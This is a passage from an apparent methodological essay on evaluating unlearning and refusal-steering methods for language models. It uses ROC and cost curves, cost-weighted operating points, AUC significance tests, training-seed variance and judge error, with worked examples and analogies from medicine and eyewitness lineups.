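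How forgetting is measured can matter as much as the scaling. On the BBC news articles in MUSE, with each of the seven methods, the model lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the articles as poorly as a retrained model. When forgetting was measured instead by how much the model reproduced the articles word for word, PINT reached the retrained model's level with 91% of utility intact, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%.

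Averaging over tests can hide where a lead comes from. Shkabrii and colleagues first averaged the three versions of TOFU, so the overall mean combines six values. A lead of 0.30 on one of them would raise the mean by 0.05, even if the methods tied on the other five. PINT's largest lead was on a test with "Gaussian poisons", random noise added to the model's inputs during its original training. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of utility, whereas the best competing method kept 63%. This lead may account for a good part of the difference between 0.95 and 0.90.

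On that test, every method got nine training runs. Elsewhere, Shkabrii and colleagues widened each method's search until its results ranged from almost no change to the target level of forgetting, and added more settings where the results changed sharply. This makes it less likely that a method lost because of poorly chosen settings, but it doesn't give every method the same number of runs. Plain gradient ascent has only a learning rate to tune, PINT has two settings, and some of the other methods have four or more. A fairer comparison would report how the area grows with the number of settings tried, so readers could compare methods at the same number.

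## Which point on the curve matters?

A developer normally releases a model at one strength, but the area under the curve averages that operating point with many others that nobody would choose. To pick the best point, and therefore the best method, a developer has to know how common target prompts are and how harmful each kind of error is.

### Deriving the best point

Let *p* be the share of target prompts among the prompts that users send. The expected cost per prompt is

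*p* × (cost of a miss) × (1 − H) + (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm) × FA

Dividing by *p* × (cost of a miss), which is the same for every method, leaves 1 − H + *m* × FA, where

*m* = [(1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm] / [*p* × cost of a miss]

The best operating point is therefore the one with the highest value of H − *m* × FA. We can read *m* as how many percentage points of hit rate a developer would give up to lower the false-alarm rate by one point.

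Here are the values for the two methods with crossing curves, with each setting written as (FA, H):

| Setting | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.02, 0.40) | 0.38 | 0.30 | **0.20** |
| A (0.05, 0.60) | 0.55 | **0.35** | 0.10 |
| A (0.20, 0.75) | 0.55 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| B (0.02, 0.20) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B (0.05, 0.50) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B (0.20, 0.95) | **0.75** | −0.05 | −1.05 |

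B's strongest setting is best when *m* is 1, A's middle setting when *m* is 5, and A's weakest setting when *m* is 10. The unaltered model has no hits and no false alarms, so it scores 0. Any setting with a negative score is worse than doing nothing.

An *m* of 10 is not extreme. If one prompt in 1,000 is a target and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, *m* is 999/100, or about 10. Out of 100,000 prompts, B's strongest setting would then suppress 95 of the 100 target responses but break about 20,000 ordinary ones, which is as bad as 200 misses. A's weakest setting would suppress only 40 target responses, but it would break only about 2,000 ordinary ones, which is as bad as 20 misses.

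On a smooth ROC curve, the best point is where the slope equals *m*. If the two distributions are normal and equally wide, the best criterion is *c* = ln(*m*)/*d′*. This extends the earlier formula for base rates to cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. With a *d′* of 2 and an *m* of 10, *c* is 1.15, the hit rate is 44% and the false-alarm rate is 1.6%.

Researchers who report plain accuracy have also chosen a value of *m*, perhaps without noticing. On a test with equal numbers of target and ordinary prompts, ranking methods by accuracy is the same as ranking them by H − FA, which sets *m* to 1. If one real prompt in 1,000 is a target, this treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

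### Two ways of steering toward refusal

*OPIUM* (2026) compares a standard refusal vector with a new steering method, OPIUM, that tries to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones:

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests not fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.5% | 43.7% |
| Standard vector | 14.1% | 61.6% |
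| OPIUM | 27.5% | 38.7% |

OPIUM dominates the unsteered model, but neither steering method dominates the other. Compared with OPIUM, the standard vector lowers the rate of harmful answers by 13.4 percentage points, but it also lowers the rate of full answers to harmless requests by 23.0 points. The two methods therefore tie when *m* is 13.4/23.0, or about 0.58, and OPIUM is better at any higher value. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the standard vector would be better only if a miss were more than about 1,700 times as bad as a false alarm.

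That calculation wrongly assumes that the harmless test requests resemble ordinary traffic. They come from FalseReject, a test of needless refusal. Suppose that only 1% of ordinary requests resemble them and that steering doesn't affect the other 99%. There would then be about ten such requests for every harmful one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, *m* is 0.1 and the standard vector is the better choice. The share of ordinary prompts in *m* must therefore count only the kind of prompt used to measure the false-alarm rate.

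The definition of a false alarm matters too. OPIUM did not fully answer 38.7% of the harmless requests, but it gave safe partial answers to most of these, and only 5.7% got neither a full nor a partial answer. A developer who considers a partial answer nearly as good as a full one would give these failures much less weight.

### Is the area under the curve a fair average?

Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that the AUC doesn't average fairly over the possible values of *m*, because the weights in the average depend on the method being measured. His objection matters when a researcher doesn't know *m* and uses the AUC instead of choosing a value.

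Hand assumes that the user of a classifier will always choose the best threshold for the costs at hand. Each ratio of costs then has a lowest achievable loss, and a researcher can average these losses over many ratios. Hand proved that the AUC is equivalent to such an average when the weight on each cost ratio comes from the distributions of the classifier's own scores. (If the curve has dents, this applies to the area under its convex hull.)

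Methods A and B show how this works. When straight lines join a method's points, all the weight falls on the values of *m* at which the two ends of a line tie. With equal numbers of target and ordinary prompts, the weight of each line is the average of its width and its height on the graph:

| *m* | Weight in A's area | Weight in B's area |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 27.5% |
| 6.7 | 11.5% | 0 |
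| 3 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 15% | 0 |
| 0.31 | 52.5% | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 42.5% |

The area for A puts 15% of its weight on the case where the two errors are equally serious, and the area for B puts none there. Hand calls this absurd, because the seriousness of an error depends on the problem and can't depend on the method.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. If *c* is the cost of a miss divided by the sum of the two costs, the default weight is 6*c*(1 − *c*), which is highest when the costs are equal and falls to zero at the extremes. The H-measure runs from 0 for a useless classifier to 1 for a perfect one. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, it is 0.41 for A and 0.63 for B, so here it ranks B above A, as the AUC does (0.82 for A and 0.90 for B).

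The H-measure and AUC can also rank classifiers differently. Hand fitted two classifiers to data on bank customers. One had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) and the other had the higher H-measure (0.038 against 0.035). Both classifiers were barely better than guessing and the differences were tiny, so the example shows only that a reversal is possible.

The default weights work poorly for removal when targets are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is a target, about 99.9% of the weight falls on cost ratios at which the unaltered model has a lower cost than any setting of A or B. Hand recommends that researchers who know something about the costs use their own weights and also report the default version.

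Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption about thresholds. People often choose a poor threshold, and one that is best on validation data may not be best on new data. Flach and colleagues instead suppose that someone draws a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If all values of 1/(1 + *m*) are equally likely, the expected loss is

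(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

The formula is the same for every classifier, so on this account the AUC is consistent. Even a perfect classifier has a loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold is often bad.

For a removal method, this would mean picking a test prompt at random and raising the strength until its response flips, which no developer does. If the prompt were an ordinary one, as nearly all prompts are in real use, the false-alarm rate would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of the released models would break more than half of their ordinary responses.

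Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accept that the AUC is consistent in one practical situation, where a quota determines how many cases get a "yes". For example, a fraud team may have time to investigate only a fixed share of transactions. But using the AUC then means assuming that every quota is equally likely, from almost no transactions to almost all of them, and a developer who removes a behavior usually has no quota.

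Hand's account better fits a developer who picks one strength and ships it, because that developer is at least trying to choose well. The account is somewhat too optimistic, because in Raj's steering experiments many settings chosen on one set of questions failed on another. But a strength slightly off the best one is still far from a random draw, and once the strength is fixed, there is nothing left to average. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) takes the other side of the dispute but reaches the same conclusion, that a fixed threshold calls for accuracy, weighted by misclassification costs if necessary.

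They also give an example in which the way of choosing a threshold affects which model has the lower expected loss. A naive Bayes model had an AUC of 0.791, and a decision tree had an AUC of 0.671. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the tree had the lower expected loss (0.375 against 0.510). When the threshold was set to give a chosen share of positive predictions, the Bayes model had the lower loss (0.188 against 0.248).

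The AUC is still the chance that a target prompt flips before an ordinary one, so a researcher can use it to study how selective a method is.

### Cost curves

Instead of averaging over costs, a researcher can plot performance against them. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, put the following quantity on the horizontal axis:

*x* = 1/(1 + *m*)

It runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses matter. The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a share of the cost of getting every case wrong:

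cost = (1 − H) × *x* + FA × (1 − *x*)

Each setting of a method becomes a straight line from FA on the left to 1 − H on the right. The unaltered model is the rising diagonal, and a model that suppresses everything is the falling one. The lowest line at each *x* shows the best choice. (Drummond and Holte use "operating point" for a combination of costs and class shares, whereas here it means a point on the curve.)

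For methods A and B, the lowest lines are:

| *m* | *x* | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | Below 0.05 | Leave the model alone |
| 6.7 to 20 | 0.05 to 0.13 | A's weakest setting |
| 2.3 to 6.7 | 0.13 to 0.30 | A's middle setting |
| 0.06 to 2.3 | 0.30 to 0.94 | B's strongest setting |
| Below 0.06 | Above 0.94 | Suppress everything |

These are the same settings that lie on the convex hull, but the table also shows when each one is worth using. At an *m* of 10, B's best settings only tie with the unaltered model, which is easy to miss on an ROC plot.

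Researchers can overlook that a method does worse than putting every case in the same class. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced an earlier comparison of ways to train decision trees when one kind of error costs more than the other. On data from a sonar test, trees trained by duplicating cases from one class beat that baseline only for *x* between 0.28 and 0.75. The earlier comparison had included cost ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, which fall outside that range.

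### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, developed a similar method for medicine. It plots the net benefit of a test, which in the terms used here is

net benefit = *p* × H − (1 − *p*) × FA × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Net benefit equals *p* × (H − *m* × FA), so for any given costs it ranks settings in the same order as a cost curve. But its unit is easier to explain, because a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as 7 hits per 100 cases with no false alarms.

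*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy. Aggressive cancer is present in 25 of them. If a new blood marker were used to choose who has a biopsy, 72 men would have one, and 22 of the cancers would be found. A urologist who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so each unnecessary biopsy is subtracted as 1/9 of a cancer found. The net benefit per 100 men is then 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 if everyone has a biopsy and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 with the marker, so using the marker is slightly worse. If the urologist would accept only four unnecessary biopsies per cancer, using the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5 compared with 6.3 if everyone has a biopsy.

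The horizontal axis of a decision curve is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would intervene. A doctor who accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found should do a biopsy when the probability of cancer is at least 10%. Similarly, a removal method may have a gate that estimates the probability that a prompt is a target. If missing a target is 100 times as bad as steering on a non-target prompt, the method should steer whenever that probability exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

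This only works if the probabilities are accurate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a model whose predictions have all been divided by ten. Its AUC doesn't change, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer is told the risk is 4% and declines a biopsy. A gate trained on equal numbers of target and ordinary prompts would tend to overestimate the probability of a target when targets are rare, so it would steer too often. Most removal methods have no probability threshold to set, so the researcher has to try the available strengths and keep the best one for each cost ratio.

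### Who could supply the costs?

A developer can estimate the share of target prompts from samples of real use, but not from the test set, because researchers choose the test set's proportions for convenience. For example, Drummond and Holte mention a DNA dataset with equal numbers of two classes that occur in nature at a ratio of about 1 to 20.

For hazardous knowledge, the expected harm from a miss depends on how likely the answer is to contribute to an attack and how much damage the attack would do. Specialists in biosecurity or computer security can estimate this better than the developer can. Most of the harm would fall on people who never used the model, which is a reason to give governments a say. Other safeguards change the estimate. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, notes that permissive models need stronger moderation downstream. If a second filter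 catches 90% of the dangerous answers that get through, the expected harm from a miss falls to a tenth and *m* is ten times higher.

Users are the best source of information about how much harm needless refusals do. A developer can ask them, or measure how often they rephrase a refused question or give up. The harm may go beyond the lost answer, since Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that badly worded refusals can make users feel shamed or provoked.

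Few people could name a value for *m*, but a question that Vickers and colleagues ask about biopsies is easy to adapt to language models: how many ordinary answers would you give up to prevent one dangerous one? They ask only for a reasonable range. Their hypothetical urologist wouldn't do a biopsy if the risk of aggressive cancer were below 5%, partly because the biopsy itself carries a 4% risk of infection, and can't imagine many patients refusing one if their cancer risk were above 20%.

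Some researchers set a cap instead. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal, counts a method as feasible for deployment only if it refuses at most 10% of benign requests. This cap selects A's middle setting from the six settings of A and B, as would any *m* between 2.3 and 6.7. But, as with a limit on MMLU losses, differences below the cap don't affect the comparison.

A developer who won't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm still implies an answer by releasing a model. When one prompt in 1,000 is a target, choosing A's middle setting over the alternatives makes sense only if a miss is between about 150 and 430 times as bad as a false alarm.

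### When the costs are unknown or disputed

Researchers who publish a new removal method usually can't know where others will use it. They should report H and FA at every strength, with the number of prompts used to measure each rate, so that readers can decide how to weigh misses against false alarms. A table like the one above, which lists the ranges of *m* where each setting is best, saves readers the calculation.

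Such a table may also show that a disagreement matters less than it seems. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a target. A security specialist thinks a miss is as bad as 300 false alarms, and a product manager thinks it is as bad as 60, so their values of *m* are 3.3 and 16.7. Both should choose method A, and they only have to agree on its strength. If a third person thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, *m* is about 1 for that person, and the three disagree about which method to use as well.

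If a single score is unavoidable, it should average only over plausible costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) derive such scores for classifiers that output probabilities in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them and the AUC at the third, which focuses on health. Scores that average over uncertain costs were rare.

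Even when the range of *m* is agreed, the scale used for averaging can change which method is better on average. Suppose that *m* is between 1 and 5 and the developer has to choose now between A's middle setting and B's strongest one. If every value of *m* is equally likely, the average of H − *m* × FA is 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B, so A is better. If every value of *x* in the same range is equally likely, the average cost on Drummond and Holte's scale is 0.167 for A and 0.150 for B, so B is better.

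## When is a difference between two curves more than noise?

Hit rates and false-alarm rates come from a limited number of prompts, and another sample would give slightly different rates. Two equally good methods will therefore almost never have identical measured curves. To judge whether a gap between two curves is real, a researcher has to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. Medical researchers developed most of the standard tests for this in the 1980s.

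### The standard error of an area

The standard error of a measurement is its typical distance from the true value because of sampling. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC. For an area *A*, measured with *n*<sub>T</sub> target prompts and *n*<sub>O</sub> ordinary prompts,

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*<sub>T</sub> − 1)(Q<sub>1</sub> − *A*²) + (*n*<sub>O</sub> − 1)(Q<sub>2</sub> − *A*²)] / (*n*<sub>T</sub> × *n*<sub>O</sub>)

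Q<sub>1</sub> is the chance that two random target prompts both outrank one random ordinary prompt, and Q<sub>2</sub> is the chance that one random target prompt outranks two random ordinary ones. The formula includes these terms because the pairs behind an AUC share prompts. With 200 prompts of each kind there are 40,000 pairs, but one odd prompt affects 200 of them. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.0015 for an AUC of 0.90, about a tenth of the correct value.

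Q<sub>1</sub> and Q<sub>2</sub> depend on the distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape makes little difference to the standard error. They recommend these approximations:

Q<sub>1</sub> = *A*/(2 − *A*)

Q<sub>2</sub> = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*)

Suppose that two removal methods have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.93, each measured with 200 target prompts and 200 ordinary ones. The formula gives standard errors of 0.016 and 0.013. If each method had its own set of prompts, the standard error of the difference is

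√(0.016² + 0.013²) = 0.021

The difference of 0.03 is then 1.44 standard errors from zero (calculated before rounding). This number is called *z*, and the usual cutoff is 1.96, because two equally good methods would differ by more than that only 5% of the time. So the second method's lead could easily be luck.

The difference could also be real. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07, so the test can't rule out a large advantage either. A study would need about 660 prompts of each kind per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the observed size, according to Hanley and McNeil's sample-size formula, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

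### Using the same prompts for both methods

Researchers can get a more precise comparison by testing both methods on the same prompts. If the sample happens to contain many target prompts that are hard to suppress, both AUCs will tend to be too low, and much of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. With a correlation of *r* between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference becomes

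√(SE<sub>1</sub>² + SE<sub>2</sub>² − 2*r* × SE<sub>1</sub> × SE<sub>2</sub>)

If *r* is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.015 and *z* rises to 2.02. The same AUCs from the same number of prompts now differ significantly, but only barely. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.001 to 0.059, and any correlation below 0.47 would leave *z* under the cutoff. The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference also falls by half, to about 330 of each kind, and the same prompts can be used to test both methods.

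Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), covers two curves measured on the same cases. Its table converts the correlation between the two sets of ratings into the correlation between the areas, assuming normal distributions. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) gives a method that doesn't need that assumption.

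DeLong's test starts by giving each target prompt the share of ordinary prompts that it outranks, and each ordinary prompt the share of target prompts that outrank it. In the earlier example, where target prompts flip at strengths 1, 2 and 4 and ordinary ones at 3, 5 and 6, the target prompts get 1, 1 and 2/3. Their average is the AUC, 0.89. To compare two methods, we subtract one method's shares from the other's, prompt by prompt. The variance of the difference between the AUCs is then

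(variance among target prompts)/*n*<sub>T</sub> + (variance among ordinary prompts)/*n*<sub>O</sub>

The subtraction accounts for the correlation, so nobody has to look it up. But it requires the results for each prompt, so readers who have only two published AUCs can't do the calculation, even if both papers used the same test.

### The bootstrap

DeLong's test works only for whole areas. The bootstrap is more flexible because it imitates the sampling directly. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, describe a version for comparing two curves from the same cases. Applied to removal methods, it has four steps:

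1. Draw 200 target prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the ordinary prompts.
2. Rebuild both methods' curves from this new sample, keeping each prompt's results for the two methods together.
3. Calculate the difference in whatever measure is of interest.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the differences is the standard error.

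The measure can be a partial area, the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, or the area under a frontier. The choice matters when the curves cross. Robin and colleagues compared a clinical scale with a blood protein as predictors of how well 141 patients would recover from a brain hemorrhage. For false-alarm rates up to 10%, the partial area was 0.031 for the scale and 0.030 for the protein, out of a possible 0.10 (*p* = 0.8). For hit rates above 90%, it was 0.043 for the scale and 0.014 for the protein (*p* = 0.005). Robin and colleagues needed a test with few false alarms, so for their purpose the two predictors did not differ significantly.

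The bootstrap fails when an observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a method suppresses the behavior on all 200 target prompts, every resample also has a 100% suppression rate, so the interval has zero width. But the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Related prompts should be resampled in groups. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features*, a 2026 study of breast imaging, resamples whole patients, keeping each patient's images together, because images of the same patient tend to resemble each other. TOFU's questions are also grouped, with 20 about each author, so the researcher should resample authors rather than questions. A forget set of 200 questions covers only ten authors, and a method that fails on one question about an author may well fail on others. If the correlation between questions about the same author is 0.2, the 200 questions give only as much information as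 200/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 42, independent ones.

### Training runs vary too

These tests treat the altered models as fixed. A significant result means that the same two models would probably still differ on new prompts, but the difference might disappear if someone trained them again. *A general model for finite-sample effects in training and testing* (Beiden, Maloof and Wagner, 2003) found that, in comparisons of two learning algorithms, variation in training contributes more to the uncertainty than the test sample does more often than not. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of a language model, changing only the random seed, and found that the variation between runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually report.

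For unlearning, there are two kinds of seed. A training seed determines the original model, and an unlearning seed determines the random choices made while altering it. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, point out that researchers usually vary only the second. If they train *I* original models and unlearn each one *J* times, the variance of the average result is

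(σ²<sub>train</sub> + σ²<sub>unlearn</sub>/*J*)/*I*

Raising *J* shrinks only the second term. For one method of unlearning a class of images, the two variances in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 and 22.9 (in squared percentage points). Ten unlearning runs from a single original model would give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten original models would give 2.5. Another method, SSD, is deterministic given the original model, so researchers have run it only once. In Lanyon and colleagues' corrected version, its results had a standard deviation of about 21 points across original models. They hadn't retuned its settings after the correction, and doing so might make it more stable.

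Most of these measurements come from small image classifiers, although Lanyon and colleagues saw the same problem in language models. Training a new Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU took them about ten minutes, so training time is a poor reason not to train more models for that test.

Random variation may also grow as removal gets stronger. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), confidence intervals over four seeds were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then steadily widened. The strong end of a trade-off curve may therefore need more repeated runs than the weak end. But some differences are far larger than the noise. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that adding a new loss term to SimNPO raised its overall score on TOFU by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over three training seeds.

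### Readers and cases

Radiology has a study design that accounts for two sources of variation, the radiologists and the patients. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) describes a typical study, in which 4 to 10 radiologists rate the same images from 25 to 100 diseased patients and as many healthy ones. The statistical analysis treats both the radiologists and the patients as samples, so its conclusions apply to other radiologists and other patients. *Training variability in the evaluation of automated classifiers* (Chen and Gallas, 2010) shows that trained classifiers correspond to the radiologists and test data to the patients.

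For removal methods, this means applying every method to each of several original models and testing all the resulting models on the same prompts. A bootstrap then resamples both seeds and prompts in each round. Sharing the original models helps for the same reason as sharing prompts, since a model that is hard to alter will lower every method's results.

Returning to the AUCs of 0.90 and 0.93 on shared prompts, suppose that the true difference between the methods varies from one training run to the next with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the average difference is still 0.03, we get:

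| Training runs per method | Prompts of each kind | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.025 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 800 | 0.021 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.017 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.012 | 2.58 |

The *z* of 2.02 was correct for the two models tested, but it overstated the evidence that the methods differ. With only one training run per method, quadrupling the number of prompts helps little. Even five runs are few, and a bootstrap over five seeds underestimates the variance between runs by about a fifth.

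A developer with only one model to alter has less reason to care about training seeds, because they want to know which method works best on that model and can treat it as fixed. A paper that recommends a method for general use has to account for variation between seeds.

### Many comparisons at once

Seven methods make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, we would expect about one of the 21 tests to be significant at the 5% level. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) combines DeLong's test with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which here would require the smallest of the 21 *p*-values to be below 0.0024. The example with shared prompts has a *p*-value of 0.043, so it would not meet that threshold.

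In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) used such a correction to compare four unlearning methods. They tested small neural networks on ten tabular datasets with ten training seeds, and one unlearning seed for each. Two of their measures use a network's internal representations. The first is how closely the representations of the forgotten records match those in a network retrained without these records, and the second is how close the forgotten records' representations are to those of the retained records. They also ran a membership inference attack and measured accuracy on the retained records.

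Four of the 24 corrected tests (six pairs of methods on four measures) showed a significant difference, all in retained accuracy and each with a *p*-value of 0.046. No pair differed significantly on the representation measures or the attack. Fine-tuning on the retained records and SCRUB both kept more accuracy than gradient ascent and NegGrad+, a version of gradient ascent with a retain loss. When the networks had to forget 5% of the records, the first two methods averaged about 85% and the other two about 84%. Accuracy varied by nearly 7 points across datasets and seeds, so a gap this small would be hard to detect without pairing the results.

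Cosma and Finke call the methods interchangeable on the representation measures, which is a stronger claim than their tests justify, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. To support it, they would have to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and show that the confidence intervals exclude anything larger. The first representation measure also depends on its baseline, which is the median retained record. In one set of tests, all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size showed significant traces of the forgotten records with that baseline, but only three did when the baseline was the mean.

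The difference in retained accuracy may reflect how strongly each method was applied. Fine-tuning and SCRUB also left accuracy on the forgotten records higher, at 85% compared with 80% to 82% for the other two. The main comparison used only one setting per method, so the tests can show a difference between operating points but not between curves.

### Frontiers that look too good

Some settings are on a frontier only because they scored well by chance on the test prompts. Suppose every setting of a method has a true hit rate of 70% at the same false-alarm rate. With 200 target prompts, the standard error of each measured hit rate is 3.2 points. On average, the best of five independent results will be 1.16 standard errors too high, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 too high. A method with five settings would therefore appear to reach 73.8%, and an equally good one with 50 settings would appear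 to reach 77.3%.

Settings tested on the same prompts share some of their sampling error, so the real gap would be smaller. A correlation of 0.5 shrinks it from 3.5 points to 2.5. But a method with more settings still gets an unearned advantage, which matters for searches as large as the 2,400 settings in the PINT comparison. Bootstrapping the frontier doesn't remove this advantage, because each resample again selects settings that scored well by chance in the original data.

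The researcher can avoid this optimistic bias by choosing the settings on one half of the prompts and measuring them on the other. Every chosen setting should stay in the second half's results, even if another now dominates it, because dropping the settings that did worse would reintroduce the bias. Halving the number of prompts makes the standard errors about 40% larger, but swapping the halves and averaging the results recovers much of the lost precision. If the chosen settings may have done well because of lucky training runs, the researcher should also retrain them with new seeds before measuring them.

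### Error bands for frontiers

Each training run produces its own frontier, and the points on different frontiers don't line up, so we can't simply average them. *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function* (Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall, 2001) proposed summarizing them with the attainment function, which gives the probability that a run produces a setting that meets a given goal, such as a hit rate of at least 60% with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. We estimate that probability as the share of runs that met the goal.

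Suppose five runs have best hit rates of 50%, 55%, 60%, 62% and 65% when the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Three of the five runs reached 60%, so the attainment function is 0.6 for that goal. It is 0.8 for a hit rate of 55% and 0.2 for 65%. The median frontier joins the highest hit rates that at least three runs reached at each false-alarm rate. The frontiers that at least two and at least four runs reached form a band around it, which spans 55% to 62% at the 5% limit.

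*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) provides software that draws these bands for two measures, and *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024) applied the technique to trade-offs between language-model architectures. A band shows how much a developer's result might depend on the training run. It isn't a confidence interval for the median frontier, and it leaves out uncertainty from the prompts unless the researcher resamples them too.

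### When the judge makes mistakes

Another language model often decides whether a response counts as suppressed. Suppose this judge overlooks a share *e* of the suppressed responses and wrongly labels a share *f* of the others as suppressed. The measured hit rate is then

H<sub>measured</sub> = (1 − *e*) × H + *f* × (1 − H)

and the same formula applies to FA. Subtracting one from the other gives

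H<sub>measured</sub> − FA<sub>measured</sub> = (1 − *e* − *f*) × (H − FA)

so the judge's mistakes pull the two rates toward each other. Here is the effect of a judge that is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, on the three invented methods used earlier to explain *d′*:

| Method | True H | True FA | True *d′* | Measured H | Measured FA | Measured *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
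| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.83 |

Method C with this judge looks about as sensitive as A and B with a perfect judge, so *d′* values from studies with different judges aren't comparable. Within one study, the methods keep the same order in this example, but C's lead shrinks from 0.75 to 0.50 and becomes harder to detect.

The judge's errors distort the comparison most at low false-alarm rates. If the judge mislabels 10% of responses, a method that breaks 1% of ordinary responses would appear to break 10.8%, and one that breaks 0.1% would appear to break 10.1%. When target prompts are rare, the tenfold difference between their true rates could decide which method to use, but the judge's errors nearly hide it. Testing more prompts would only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values.

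If people label a random sample of the responses, the researcher can estimate *e* and *f* and reverse the formula:

H = (H<sub>measured</sub> − *f*)/(1 − *e* − *f*)

For method C, this gives (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.90. The correction needs separate error rates for each method and each kind of prompt, unless those rates are similar in the sample. A judge may label plain refusals correctly every time but make mistakes on partial answers or muddled text. It would then underrate a method that produces more of those outputs, and could reverse the ranking.

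## What changed when other fields adopted ROC analysis?

Psychologists who studied police lineups or logical reasoning used simpler scores for decades before turning to ROC analysis. The switch cast doubt on a widely accepted finding in each area and started new disputes about what an ROC curve measures.

### A ratio that changed police practice

In a police lineup, a witness looks for the perpetrator among a suspect and several fillers, people the police know are innocent. The witness sees everyone at once in a simultaneous lineup, but in a sequential lineup sees one person at a time and decides about each in turn. In experiments, researchers stage the crime, so they know whether the suspect is guilty. Identifying a guilty suspect counts as a hit, identifying an innocent suspect counts as a false alarm, and picking a filler counts as neither.

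For decades, researchers compared lineup procedures by the ratio H/FA, which they call the diagnosticity ratio. Steblay, Dysart and Wells combined 72 tests with 13,143 witnesses in 2011 and concluded that sequential lineups were better. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, give these averages from that review:

| Lineup | H | FA | H/FA |
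|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.86 |
| Sequential | 0.44 | 0.15 | 2.93 |

Findings like these influenced the police. By 2013, about a third of US police precincts used sequential lineups, according to a survey cited in *When more data steer us wrong* (Rotello, Heit and Dubé, 2014).

Wixted and Mickes objected in 2012 that the ratio rises whenever witnesses become more cautious. In an earlier experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses viewed 600 lineups that included the thief and 600 that didn't. If we count only identifications made with at least 90% confidence, there were 54 hits, and 10 wrong identifications in the lineups without the thief, or 1.25 for each of the eight faces. The ratio is 54/1.25, or about 43, but 91% of the thieves escape identification, so maximizing the ratio would mean ignoring nearly every witness.

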